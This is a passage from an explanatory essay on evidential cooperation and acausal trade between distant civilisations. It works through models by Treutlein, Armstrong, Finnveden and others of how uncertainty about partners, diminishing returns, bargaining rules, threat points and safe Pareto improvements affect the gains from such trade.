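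### Doubt about how others decide

So far, every civilisation has been a potential cooperator. Treutlein also considers a universe in which only some civilisations decide in the relevant way. He assumes that the others act independently of these civilisations. A cooperator therefore expects the others to act the same way whether or not it compromises, so it can ignore them when comparing the two options.

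Let c(t′) be the probability that a civilisation of type t′ is a cooperator. The gain or loss from each type counts only if its members are cooperators, so p(t′|t) becomes p(t′|t) × c(t′) in the condition for gain. Believing that half of the Bs are cooperators has the same effect on the decision as believing that all Bs are cooperators but are half as common.

If every type is equally likely to cooperate, doubt about cooperation doesn't change whether the compromise is worthwhile when the number of civilisations (n) is large. For example, if As and Bs are equally common and 10% of each are cooperators, both weights fall from 50% to 5%. The compromise is still worthwhile because 2 × 5% is more than 5%, but the total gain is smaller, so more civilisations are needed to make up for each one's own sacrifice. The compromise breaks even with 21 civilisations instead of three.

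Unequal doubt is more damaging. If a type A civilisation thinks that 90% of As are cooperators but only 30% of Bs are, the weights are 45% and 15%. It would gain 2 × 15% = 30% of a unit per civilisation from the compromise and lose 45%, so compromising would leave it worse off. Its decision is the same as if everyone were a cooperator and As were three times as common as Bs.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents' decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. He takes this as a reason to doubt that ECL can guide humans and early AI systems, and probably advanced superintelligences too. In the example with equally common types, the compromise stops being worthwhile once the share of cooperators among the Bs is less than half the share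 among the As. If DiGiovanni is right, an agent's own decision gives it the least evidence about the choices of the civilisations that can offer the most in trade.

Changing the weights can't represent every kind of doubt. Treutlein acknowledges that treating the second group as independent isn't entirely realistic. A cooperator might think, for example, that those civilisations are more likely to act selfishly if it compromises. Giving them a smaller weight, or none, wouldn't account for this negative correlation.

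### One possible partner or a share of many

An agent might think there is a 1% chance that a single partner exists, or it might know that 1% of a vast population are suitable partners. The two cases can lead to opposite decisions, even though the percentage is the same.

The table uses the same payoffs as before. In the last two rows, there are a million other civilisations, and any that are neither A nor B produce nothing that either type values. All As and Bs make the same choice.

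| What a type A civilisation believes | Expected gain from Bs | Expected loss, including its own | Does the compromise pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a 1% chance that one B exists, and there is nobody else | 0.02 | 1 | No |
| 1% of the others are Bs and 1% are As | 20,000 | 10,001 | Yes |
| There is a 1% chance that all the others are Bs and a 1% chance that they are all As | 20,000 | 10,001 | Yes |

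With only one possible partner, the civilisation gives up 1 unit for certain in return for a 1% chance of 2 units, but the partner would have to be at least 50% likely to exist for this to be worthwhile. In the large population, Bs are just as unlikely to turn up in any particular place, but so are As, so the compromise is worthwhile as long as there are more than half as many Bs as As.

The last two rows give the same answer because the formula depends only on the expected number of civilisations of each type, whether that number is certain or comes from a small chance of a very large number. In the last row, the civilisation will probably get nothing for its sacrifice, but its expected return is the same.

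This equivalence depends on utilities being additive. Suppose a civilisation's utility were the square root of the total amount it receives. Then 20,000 units for certain would be worth about 141, while a 1% chance of 2 million units would be worth only about 14, though the expected amount is the same. Treutlein's model excludes utility functions like this one.

A large population also helps less if it contains nearly as many value systems as civilisations. If every civilisation has unique goals, the one deciding shares its type with no others, and the expected number of civilisations of each other type stays at about one however large the population becomes. The deciding civilisation's sacrifice is then no longer negligible compared with what any one type could offer. Treutlein notes that this could make the situation more like a game with only a few players.

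A known share and an uncertain one can look the same to one side of a trade but different to the other. Suppose a type A civilisation thinks 10% of the others are Bs and the rest are As. If this is a known share, the Bs also know that 90% of civilisations are As. A full compromise would be a bad deal for the As, but they could devote a tenth of their effort to it while the Bs devote all of theirs. For each other civilisation in the universe, a type A civilisation would then gain 0.2 units from Bs and lose 0.09 from As. A type B civilisation would gain 0.18 from As and lose 0.1 from Bs. In this example, some such compromise benefits both types whatever the known shares are, as long as neither is zero and the population is large enough.

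But the type A civilisation might instead have reached its 10% probability for Bs by updating on its own type. This could happen if the two types started out equally likely and civilisations tend to resemble each other. The Bs would then think that only 10% of the others are As. To benefit from a compromise, each type would need the other to devote at least 4.5 times as large a share of its effort as it does itself. Both conditions can't hold at once, so no compromise can benefit both types, even though the type A civilisation gives the Bs the same probability as before.

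## How much trade is lost as partners become less certain?

In most of the examples with types A and B, a civilisation had to choose between full compromise and none, so doubt about its partners didn't change its decision until the doubt crossed a threshold. Agents that can vary how much they help will also respond to smaller doubts, by helping less. If their partners do the same, trade shrinks both because an agent probably has fewer partners and because each partner gives less.

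### The double decrease

Stuart Armstrong worked out this effect in 2017, in his series on acausal trade. In his example, two agents can each raise the other's utility, but the helper loses more of its own utility with each extra unit it gives. An agent that has already given x units loses utility at a rate of x per further unit, so giving x units lowers its own utility by x²/2 in total.

If each agent is certain that the other exists and will make the same choice, each receives one unit for every unit it gives. Both therefore gain by giving more until the marginal cost reaches 1. Each then gives 1 unit at a total cost of 1/2, for a net gain of 1/2.

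Now suppose each agent thinks the other exists only with probability q. An agent that gives x still loses x²/2 by giving it, but now expects only qx in return. Its expected net gain, qx − x²/2, is highest when x = q. Each agent therefore gives q, and its expected net gain is q² − q²/2 = q²/2.

| Probability that the partner exists (q) | Each gives | Cost | Expected return | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
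| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". When q falls from 1 to 0.1, the partner is a tenth as likely to exist and gives a tenth as much if it does, so the gain falls to a hundredth of what it was. The agents are still right to cut back, because if both went on giving 1 unit when q was 0.1, each would give up 0.5 for an expected return of 0.1.

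Doubt about whether a partner exists is one possible cause of lost trade. Armstrong expects the same effect from doubts about what partners value, whether they will defect, or whether the agents can agree on a deal, as long as these doubts lower the number of trading partners each agent expects to have.

### Fewer partners or less certain ones

If everyone knows who is in the network, shrinking it doesn't always cause a double decrease. Suppose three agents are certain to exist, and each can help the other two by giving up the same amount as before. Each gives 1 unit to each of the other two, loses 1 in total and receives 2, for a net gain of 1. With n partners, the net gain is n/2. Losing half the partners halves the gain, because those that remain still give each other as much as before.

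The double decrease returns if helping several agents at once takes fewer resources than helping them separately. In an example from LessWrong, one agent wants staples and another wants green objects, so making green staples helps both. Suppose that helping two partners together takes two thirds of the resources needed to help them separately. With three agents, every agent does best to give 1.5 units to each of the others. Doing so uses 1.5 units of its resources, and it receives 3 in return, for a net gain of 1.5. If one agent disappears, so does the saving, and each remaining agent loses half its partners but two thirds of its gain, which falls to 0.5.

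Having many unlikely partners is worse than having a few certain ones, even if the expected number is the same. Suppose an agent has ten possible partners with different goals, and each exists with probability 0.1. On average, one of them exists, but the agent doesn't know which, so it gives 0.1 units to each. Its total expected gain is 0.05, a tenth of what it would get from one certain partner. It would need a hundred such possible partners to gain as much as it would from the certain one.

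Armstrong concludes that there could still be a lot of acausal trade if there are enough possible partners. But the calculation assumes that helping the hundredth candidate is no harder than helping the first, which may not be true of an agent with limited resources.

### Square-root and logarithmic returns

How quickly trade shrinks also depends on how quickly the returns to resources diminish. Treutlein compares two cases, each with two types of player in a very large population. The two types have the same prior probability, and all players have the same resources to divide between their own type's goals and the other type's. Let p be the probability a player gives to any other player sharing its type. At p = 0.5 it expects half of the others to be potential trading partners, and at p = 1 it expects none to be.

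The two types' situations are symmetric, so the Nash bargaining solution is the best compromise in which each type devotes the same share, s, of its resources to the other's goals.

In the square-root case, the utility from resources is the square root of the amount spent. Taking each player's budget as 1, a player expects an average of

p√(1 − s) + (1 − p)√s

from each other player. Without trade, s is zero and the player expects p. The best value of s is (1 − p)²/[p² + (1 − p)²], which raises the expected utility by a proportion of

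√(1 − 2p(1 − p))/p − 1.

In the logarithmic case, each player has R units of resources, and spending y units on a goal produces log y units of utility. The best share to devote to the other type is now 1 − p, and the proportional gain is

[p log(pR) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)R)]/(p log R) − 1.

The table gives the results of these formulas.

| Probability that another player shares one's type (p) | Square root: share given | Square root: gain | Logarithmic: share given | Logarithmic: gain if R = 100 | Logarithmic: gain if R = 10⁹ |
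|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain falls to less than a sixtieth of its original size with square-root returns, but only to about a tenth with logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources.

The gain from trade depends on r = (1 − p)/p, the probability of the other type relative to one's own. When r is small, the gain with square-root returns is close to r²/2, which is Armstrong's formula with r in place of q. With logarithmic returns and vast resources, the gain approaches r, so it falls in proportion to r rather than r².

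With logarithmic returns, trade can also stop completely. Spending a single unit on a goal produces nothing, because log 1 is zero, so trade stops when the amount each player would devote to the other type, (1 − p)R, falls below 1. (Treutlein's paper gives the condition as p > 1/R, but this doesn't match his formulas.) With 100 units of resources, trade stops when p rises above 99%. With a billion units, it continues until a player thinks that fewer than one in a billion of the others belong to the other type.

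Doubt about how others decide can also lower r. In the earlier example, 90% of one's own type but only 30% of the other type were cooperators, and r was 1/3, the same as when p is 0.75. DiGiovanni's argument about correlated decisions is another reason to expect a low r.

### Why the shape of returns matters

Suppose p is 0.9 and both types consider giving each other 10% of their resources. With square-root returns, a player's own type would produce 5.1% less for its goals, and the other type's contribution would produce 32% as much for those goals as a full budget would. The player thinks 90% of the others share its type, so it weights the loss by 0.9 and the gain by 0.1. The weighted loss is 4.6% and the weighted gain is 3.2%, so the deal isn't worthwhile.

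With logarithmic returns and a budget of a billion units, the player's own type would produce only 0.5% less, because log(900 million) is almost as large as log(1 billion). The other type's contribution of 100 million units would produce 89% as much as the full budget would. After weighting, the loss is still about 0.5% and the gain is 8.9%.

The same comparison, applied to each additional unit, determines how much the players should give. At p = 0.9, a player thinks its own type is nine times as common as the other. So moving one more unit to the other type's goals is worthwhile only if that unit would produce at least nine times as much there as it would for the player's own goals.

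- **Square root.** An extra unit produces 1/(2√y), where y is the amount already spent. For it to produce nine times as much, the amount already spent must be 81 times smaller. Each type therefore gives the other 1/81 of what it keeps. This produces 1/9 as much utility, and the other type is 1/9 as common, so its total contribution is only 1/81 of what the player's own type produces.
- **Logarithmic.** An extra unit produces 1/y, so the amount already spent needs to be only nine times smaller. Each type gives the other 1/9 of what it keeps. With vast resources this produces almost as much utility as the larger amount, so the total contribution falls by little more than the factor of nine that comes from the other type's rarity.

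The gain from trade shrinks faster when returns diminish slowly. For example, if utility is the amount spent raised to the power 0.8, the gain is 15% at p = 0.5 but only 0.08% at p = 0.75. If returns don't diminish at all, these players gain nothing from trade even at p = 0.5, because a unit taken from one goal produces just as much for the other.

### Paretotopia

The logarithmic case builds on Drexler's argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018). He expects advanced AI to enormously expand what people can produce, and argues that this would give them less reason to fight over resources. He calls the range of outcomes in which everyone gains a great deal "Paretotopia".

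Suppose two parties start with half a unit of resources each and their utility is logarithmic. If the total grows by 50%, an even split raises each party's utility by 0.4. A party that takes 90% instead gains 1.0, while the other ends up 1.2 worse off than at the start. If the total grows a thousandfold, an even split raises each party's utility by 6.9. A party that takes 90% gains 7.5, less than a tenth more, and the other still gains 5.3. Drexler argues that trying to get this small extra gain isn't worth the risk of conflict.

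Drexler's parties know the others exist and can negotiate with them, so he isn't concerned with uncertainty about partners. But his argument and Treutlein's both rely on the fact that, under logarithmic utility, a modest share of a vast amount is worth almost as much as all of it.

Drexler used logarithmic utility as an illustration. A later article, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, points out that every doubling is equally valuable in this model, whereas most people would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million. This suggests that people's returns may diminish even faster than logarithmically, which would make trade more robust. The article also notes that the argument applies to a single decision about a huge expansion, not to a series of small steps.

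The percentages for the logarithmic case also need some caution because they depend on R, the ratio of a player's resources to the amount that gives zero utility. It isn't obvious what that amount would be for a civilisation. At p = 0.9, reducing R from a billion to 100 cuts the gain from 9.4% to 3.3%.

### The cost of working out whom to help

Neither Armstrong nor Treutlein accounts for the effort of finding out what possible partners want. Even a small fixed amount of effort can end trade when the gains are already low. In Armstrong's example, suppose that working out how to help subtracts 0.02 from an agent's gain of q²/2. This hardly matters when q is 1 and the gain is 0.5, but when q is below 0.2 the gain is less than 0.02, so an agent that expects this does better not to start.

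Buhler argues in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* that humans would probably lose more by trying to predict their counterparts' values than they would gain from cooperating. He wrote the post in 2023 and published it later with a warning that it may not reflect his current views. He thinks the link between two agents' decisions is fragile, because it requires them to process similar evidence in similar ways. A person's mood, or who presents an argument to them, might be enough to break it. He concludes that agents whose decisions are still linked to a person's either share that person's values or have values that are very hard to predict. Predicting them might take extremely accurate simulations, which would leave fewer resources for the person's original goals.

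The effort of working out the distribution of values matters less in a very large population, since an agent could do it once and use the answer for all its partners. Buhler accepts that the gains might be large if there are enough linked agents, even if only a tiny fraction have different values. But a large population doesn't help an agent that gets the distribution wrong and devotes its resources to goals that none of its partners have.

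These costs may also affect who receives help. A suggestion on LessWrong is that agents with simple goals will find it easier to trade, because others can work out what they want and even agents with different priors are likely to think of them.

### Unequal partners

Armstrong's two agents are equally good at helping each other, as are Treutlein's two types. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* gives a condition for trade between agents who are unequal in this respect. In one example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. Each thinks that taking part makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to take part. If the deal has Bob transfer $2.33, Alice expects to gain 0.5 × $2.33 − $1, or about 17 cents. Bob expects to gain 0.5 × $5 − $2.33, which is also about 17 cents.

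Finnveden calls the increase in probability an agent's perceived influence, and the benefit it can provide per unit of cost its leverage. If at least one agent can scale its help up or down in proportion to the cost, a deal that both expect to gain from exists whenever

Alice's influence × Bob's influence × Alice's leverage × Bob's leverage > 1.

Here the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25. Alice's high leverage makes up for Bob having none to spare.

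In a large population, an agent that takes part also makes others of its own type more likely to do so, and it loses from their sacrifices too. Finnveden therefore divides each side's influence on the other type by its influence on its own. Suppose one type wants paperclips but can make six staples with the resources needed for one paperclip, while another type wants staples and needs the same resources to make either. If each type's influence is 10 percentage points on the other type and 20 on its own, the product is (0.1/0.2) × (0.1/0.2) × 6 × 1 = 1.5, so they can trade. With one agent of each type, the product would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06.

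The number of agents on each side doesn't affect this condition, because the smaller group receives help from more agents and can accept a smaller contribution from each. Finnveden notes that this assumes both sides agree on the numbers. They may not, because each agent's own existence is evidence that its type is common.

### When one side doubts more than the other

Suppose Alice thinks Bob exists with probability 0.8, but Bob thinks Alice exists with probability only 0.1. Neither has to be mistaken, since Bob may be a common kind of agent and Alice a rare one. Suppose also that each can pay $1 to give the other $3. With these probabilities as their influence, Finnveden's product is 0.8 × 0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.72, which is below 1, so no deal benefits both. If each gave the other a probability of 0.45, the average of 0.8 and 0.1, the product would be 1.82 and they could trade.

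With Armstrong's costs, some deal is possible as long as neither probability is zero, because the first bit of help costs the giver almost nothing. But unequal doubt reduces what the agents can gain. If Alice gives x and Bob gives y, Alice expects 0.8y − x²/2 and Bob expects 0.1x − y²/2. The table shows the deal that maximises the product of their gains and compares it with cases of equal doubt.

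| Alice's probability for Bob | Bob's probability for Alice | Alice gives | Bob gives | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Alice is equally confident about Bob in the first and third rows, but Bob's doubt about her cuts her gain by three quarters. She has to give twice as much as she would receive, because Bob discounts anything she offers by 90%. Their combined gain is half what it would be if both probabilities were 0.45.

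According to LessWrong, an unusual agent can't tell distant partners that it exists. It may take its own existence as evidence that its type is more common than it had thought, but only agents of the same type have this evidence. Other agents hardly take it into account, so it gains little from trade and has less reason to take part. If all agents are unusual enough and have different enough goals, there may be no acausal trade at all.

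As in the earlier example of a known 10% share, being rare is less of a problem if everyone agrees on how common each type is. In another of Treutlein's examples with square-root returns, all players think three quarters of the others belong to one type and a quarter to the other. Under his compromise, both types devote about 85% of their resources to the common type's goals and 15% to the rare type's. The common type gains about 23% and the rare type about 55%. When p was 0.75, the gain was only 5.4%, because each type thought the other was rare.

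All these calculations assume that each side knows how much the other doubts it. Suppose Alice and Bob each wrongly assume that the other's probability equals their own. Alice then gives 0.8 and expects Bob to do the same, but Bob gives only 0.1. Alice loses 0.32 in exchange for an expected return of 0.08, so she would have done better not to trade. Bob loses 0.005 for the same expected return. Treutlein leaves open how much of the gains from trade would be lost through mistakes like this, when agents have different models of the situation or choose different compromises.

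## Which compromise should an agent choose when no partner can be asked?

Agents with accurate beliefs about each other can still lose from trade if they choose different compromises. An agent that decides to cooperate must still choose how much effort to spend on each partner's goals, and a great many divisions of effort are dependency equilibria. Partners who never meet can't negotiate a division, so they have to work it out separately and arrive at the same answer.

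### One set of weights for everybody

Suppose two civilisations, A and B, each have one unit of resources and square-root returns, and each is certain the other will do its part. Each gives some weight to both sets of goals and divides its resources to maximise the weighted sum.

| A's weights (A's goals : B's goals) | B's weights (A's goals : B's goals) | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 0 : 1 | 1 | 1 |
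| 2 : 1 | 1 : 2 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 : 1 | 1.5 : 1 | 1.66 | 1.11 |
| 2 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 1.79 | 0.89 |

In the second row, each civilisation counts its own goals double, and both do worse than with equal weights. At the margin, A could give up a little of its own utility to produce twice as much for B, and B could do the same for A. If both did so, both would gain.

Treutlein proves a general version of this for players whose utilities are sums of separate contributions. If all players maximise the same weighted sum of utilities, with positive weights, the outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. If any two players use different weights, the outcome is not Pareto optimal, provided the limits on what each player can produce form a smooth curve. (If the curve has a corner, slightly different weights may lead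 to the same action.) *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) likewise argued that everyone should maximise the same impartially weighted sum to get the full gains from trade.

The last three rows are all Pareto optimal, so this result doesn't determine which weights to use. In the last row, B would do better without a deal.

Agreeing on weights may not be enough if returns don't diminish. Suppose A and B each have one unit of resources, and a unit always produces one unit of utility, whichever goal it goes to. With equal weights, A might split its resources evenly while B spends everything on A's goals. A then gets 1.5 and B gets 0.5, half of what B could have produced alone. Treutlein thinks this is unlikely in practice, because it requires both players to face exactly the same constant rate of exchange between the two goals.

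### Normalising utilities

Choosing weights is difficult partly because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of a civilisation's utilities by ten leaves its preferences unchanged but gives it ten times as much influence on a simple sum. Oesterheld suggested putting everyone's utilities on a common scale before adding them, for example by giving each the same variance across the possible outcomes. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord showed in 2020 that, under strong assumptions about ignorance, equalising the variance gives everyone an equal chance of changing the group's choice.

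Treutlein objects that the resulting compromise may leave some players worse off. In his example, each player can pursue its own goals or take one other action. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 pursues its own goals | Player 2 takes its other action |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 pursues its own goals** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **Player 1 helps player 2** | −1, 3 | −4, 2 |

Both players' payoffs have the same variance across the four outcomes, so normalising them doesn't change their relative weights. The sum of the payoffs is highest when player 1 helps and player 2 pursues its own goals, which gives player 1 −1 instead of 0. Player 2 can't compensate player 1, because its only other action makes both worse off.

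A civilisation that didn't yet know which player it would be might accept a rule that takes 1 point from one player and gives the other 3. But Treutlein replies that even a civilisation with very little information has some beliefs about its position, and will refuse a compromise it expects to lose from.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The Nash bargaining solution avoids this problem by starting from the disagreement point, which is what each player would get without a deal. Among the outcomes that give everyone at least this much, it selects the one that maximises the product of the players' gains. Multiplying one player's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same.

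When players have private types, the solution maximises

Π (x_t − d_t)^p(t), multiplied over all types t.

Here x_t is what type t expects from the compromise, d_t is what it expects without one, and p(t) is its prior probability. Harsanyi and Selten derived these weights in 1972 for games between two players. Treutlein uses them for larger populations and thinks the derivation could carry over, but he doesn't prove it.

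He applies the formula to the earlier example with square-root returns, in which everyone agrees that one type is three times as common as the other. Without trade, the common type gets 0.75 and the rare type 0.25. The table compares his result with two alternatives.

| Compromise | Common type gets | Rare type gets |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Nash solution, weighted by prior probability | 0.92 | 0.39 |
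| Nash solution, equal weight for each type | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Everyone divides resources equally between the two types' goals | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The equal division may look fair, but the common type does worse than it would without trade.

Harsanyi and Selten's weights are the types' prior probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on how finely we sort players into types. If each type had equal weight instead, splitting the common type into three equally likely types with identical values and abilities would raise its result from 0.88 to 0.92.

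Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution could be a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to find it the obvious choice. He doesn't claim that distant civilisations literally bargain. The Nash solution follows from a few plausible axioms, including that removing options the players wouldn't have chosen must not change the outcome. It is also the limit of the outcome in a model where two players take turns making offers, as the risk of talks breaking down after each offer approaches zero.

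The main rival to the Nash solution is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives players gains in proportion to the most that each could have gained. Treutlein found more than ten times as many papers on Google Scholar when he searched for the Nash solution with related terms than when he searched for its rival. He admits that this may partly reflect Nash's fame and the Nash solution having come first. Neither is a reason to expect another civilisation to prefer it. Treutlein also says that the inference "if I choose the Nash solution, others will too" rests on a judgement of psychological plausibility, not a game-theoretic argument.

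### What would happen without a deal?

Civilisations that use the same formula can still reach different answers if they assume different disagreement points, meaning the outcome if there is no deal. One natural choice is the Nash equilibrium, in which everyone pursues their own goals. Another is the threat point, which Nash proposed in 1953. Each player chooses what it would do without a deal in order to improve its share of the deal.

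Treutlein shows how much this can matter with a prisoner's dilemma in which player 2 has a third option, harming player 1 at a small loss to itself.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 harms player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

The Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 3. Starting from there, the Nash bargaining solution is mutual cooperation, for 4 each.

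At the threat point, player 1 defects and player 2 harms it, so player 1 gets −3 and player 2 gets 2. Player 1 now has far more to lose if there is no deal, and the solution becomes 2.5 for player 1 and 4.75 for player 2. Treutlein reports the result as 5.5 and 2.75, the gains over the threat point. Under this deal, player 1 always cooperates, while player 2 defects three quarters of the time. Player 1 would have done better if both had defected.

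The outcome based on threats is also a dependency equilibrium, so requiring a dependency equilibrium doesn't rule it out. Treutlein gives other reasons to doubt that threats should count. Carrying out a threat means acting against one's own interests, which requires an ability to commit that humans often lack. It also seems reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to coercion. Finally, nobody in ECL makes actual threats, although nobody bargains either, and Treutlein accepts that threats might matter for the same reasons that bargaining theory does.

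### When a subgroup prefers its own deal

A compromise that benefits everyone may still fail if some players can do better by leaving the others out. Treutlein calls a compromise coalitionally stable if no subgroup can secure more for all its members on its own.

In one of his examples, three players each get 3 without a deal. Players 1 and 2 can help each other efficiently and can also help player 3, who can do very little for them. The Nash bargaining solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67, even though player 3 keeps pursuing its own goals and contributes nothing. Players 1 and 2 could get 5 each by trading only with each other.

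Leaving out player 3 may be a mistake in a large population. In his invitation to comment on a draft of the 2017 paper, Oesterheld argued that an agent can have reason to help someone who can't help it. Doing so makes it more likely that other agents in a similar position will do the same, and some of them may be able to help the first agent. This works only if the agent's decision about player 3 is evidence about decisions that could benefit it. If only players 1 and 2 can help each other, neither gains from including player 3.

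Using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point can rule out stability altogether. In another of Treutlein's examples, players 1 and 2 get 5 each without a deal and player 3 gets 15, because player 3 happens to benefit when the other two pursue their separate goals. Players 1 and 2 can instead get 8 each by pursuing a goal they share, which leaves player 3 with only 5. Player 3 won't accept less than 15 and the other two won't accept less than 8 each, but no outcome gives all three players these amounts.

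If utilities are sums of separate contributions, some stable outcome always exists when players outside a subgroup might respond with the least helpful strategy that would be Pareto optimal for some group they belong to. Treutlein therefore suggests a different disagreement point, in which each player does the best it can when all the others respond this way. He presents this as a way to get a stable bargaining solution, but the Nash solution in the first example remains unstable. Each player's default there is still 3, so the Nash solution doesn't change and players 1 and 2 still prefer to leave. That game has a stable outcome, with 5 each for players 1 and 2 and 3 for player 3, but choosing it requires a different rule.

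### A population with more than one fair rule

Partners may therefore disagree about the bargaining rule, the weights, the disagreement point and who should take part, even if they all want to be fair. How much they lose by disagreeing depends on whether their actions must fit together.

In the population with a common and a rare type, suppose the common type weights the types by their prior probability while the rare type weights them equally. The common type gets 0.91 and the rare type 0.41, each between what that type would get under the two rules. The mismatch wastes only about 0.1% of what they could have produced, because each civilisation's contribution is useful whatever the others do and the two rules recommend fairly similar actions.

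Players can lose much more from a mismatch when they make claims on a fixed amount. Treutlein considers three players dividing a surplus of one unit. Players 1 and 2 have the same values, and player 3 has different ones. The Nash solution counts the shared values twice and so gives them 2/3 of the surplus, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each set of values half.

Suppose players 1 and 2 make a joint claim on a surplus of 1, player 3 makes a separate claim without seeing theirs, and everyone loses the surplus if the two claims total more than 1.

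| | Player 3 uses Nash (claims 1/3) | Player 3 uses Kalai–Smorodinsky (claims 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| **The pair uses Nash (claims 2/3)** | All of the surplus goes to the players | They lose all of it |
| **The pair uses Kalai–Smorodinsky (claims 1/2)** | They leave 1/6 unclaimed | All of the surplus goes to the players |

If each side is equally likely to use either rule, they lose 29% of the surplus on average.

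A player that knows these probabilities may do better by departing from its own rule. The pair can always get 1/2 by claiming it. If it claims 2/3, it succeeds only when player 3 uses the Nash rule, so the larger claim is better only if that is more than 3/4 likely. Player 3 can always get 1/3 by claiming it, and should claim 1/2 only if the pair is more than 2/3 likely to use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. When both rules are equally common, both sides do best by making the smaller claim, which wastes 1/6 of the surplus every time but avoids losing all of it.

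### Improvements that don't depend on choosing a rule

Another approach is to leave the disagreement in place and reduce the damage it does. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements in 2022 for people who have representatives play a game for them. A safe Pareto improvement changes the representatives' instructions so that everyone does at least as well as under the original instructions, however the representatives would have played. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery for it, giving each the same chance of winning as in the war. Both countries can see that the lottery is better without knowing those chances, because it avoids the damage of a war.

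Oesterheld and Conitzer's players assign no probabilities to how their representatives will play. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study players who have beliefs about each other's programs, which may be wrong. In their example, two assistants schedule a meeting, which happens only if both choose the same slot out of three. Slot 1 is worth 3 points to player 1 and 1 point to player 2, and slot 2 is worth the reverse. Slot 3 is worth 1 point to each.

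If each player thinks the other's program will probably give way to a firm demand, each submits a program that always insists on its own favourite. They then never meet, and both get nothing.

A renegotiating program adds a second stage:

1. It works out what both players' default programs would do against each other.
2. If both programs have the same rule for replacing a bad outcome with a better one, it plays its part in the better outcome.
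3. Otherwise, it acts as its default program would.

For example, both players could agree to use slot 3 whenever they would otherwise fail to meet. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that each player does at least as well, given its beliefs, by using some program that renegotiates in this way. The proof assumes players are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. Renegotiating changes the outcome only if the other program renegotiates in the same way, and then both players do at least as well as they would have without it.

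The players still have to choose the same improvement, so part of the original problem remains. To make agreement more likely, each program can list all the outcomes it would accept instead of naming one. If the lists overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome on both. A player's list can also depend on the other player's program.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show that players using such programs have no reason to settle for less than their own lowest payoff across all Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the scheduling game this is 1 point each, the value of slot 3, so players who would have missed each other can secure at least that much. They could average 2 points each by tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2, but the result doesn't guarantee that they will ever agree to do so.

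The guarantee stops there because more generous concessions can backfire. Suppose player 1 adds to its list an outcome worth 2 points to each player. A player 2 that would have accepted slot 1, for 1 point, now has a reason to remove slot 1 from its own list. If player 1 adds only outcomes that give player 2 no more than 1 point, player 2 gains nothing by becoming less flexible. The proof assumes that players are certain the others won't respond harmfully to such additions.

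An offer to accept 1 point each helps player 1 if the two players would otherwise have failed to agree. But even this offer can hurt if they would have agreed on something better for player 1, because the selection rule might now pick 1 point each instead. A program that reads its counterpart can make the offer only when it helps. An agent that can't observe its counterparts has to weigh the two cases by their probabilities.

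### Fair traders and extortioners

The same difficulty arises when some partners trade fairly and others make threats. In the game where player 2 can harm player 1, suppose player 1 faces a population with three kinds of partner:

- Fair traders always cooperate, which gives player 1 a payoff of 4.
- Opportunists demand the deal that gives player 1 only 2.5 if they predict that it will give in to threats. Otherwise, they trade fairly.
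- Stubborn extortioners always demand that deal, and carry out their threat if player 1 refuses, leaving it with −3.

Compared with giving in, refusing threats gains an agent 1.5 points with each opportunist and loses it 5.5 with each stubborn extortioner. Refusing is therefore better only if there are at least 3.7 times as many opportunists as stubborn extortioners. If 60% of partners are fair, 32% are opportunists and 8% are stubborn extortioners, refusing averages 3.44 points and giving in averages 3.40. If opportunists are instead 30% and stubborn extortioners 10%, refusing averages 3.30 and giving in still averages 3.40.

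Player 1 would do better still by giving in only to stubborn extortioners. But opportunists would then have a reason to appear stubborn. And if opportunists can't predict player 1's policy at all, refusing no longer deters them.

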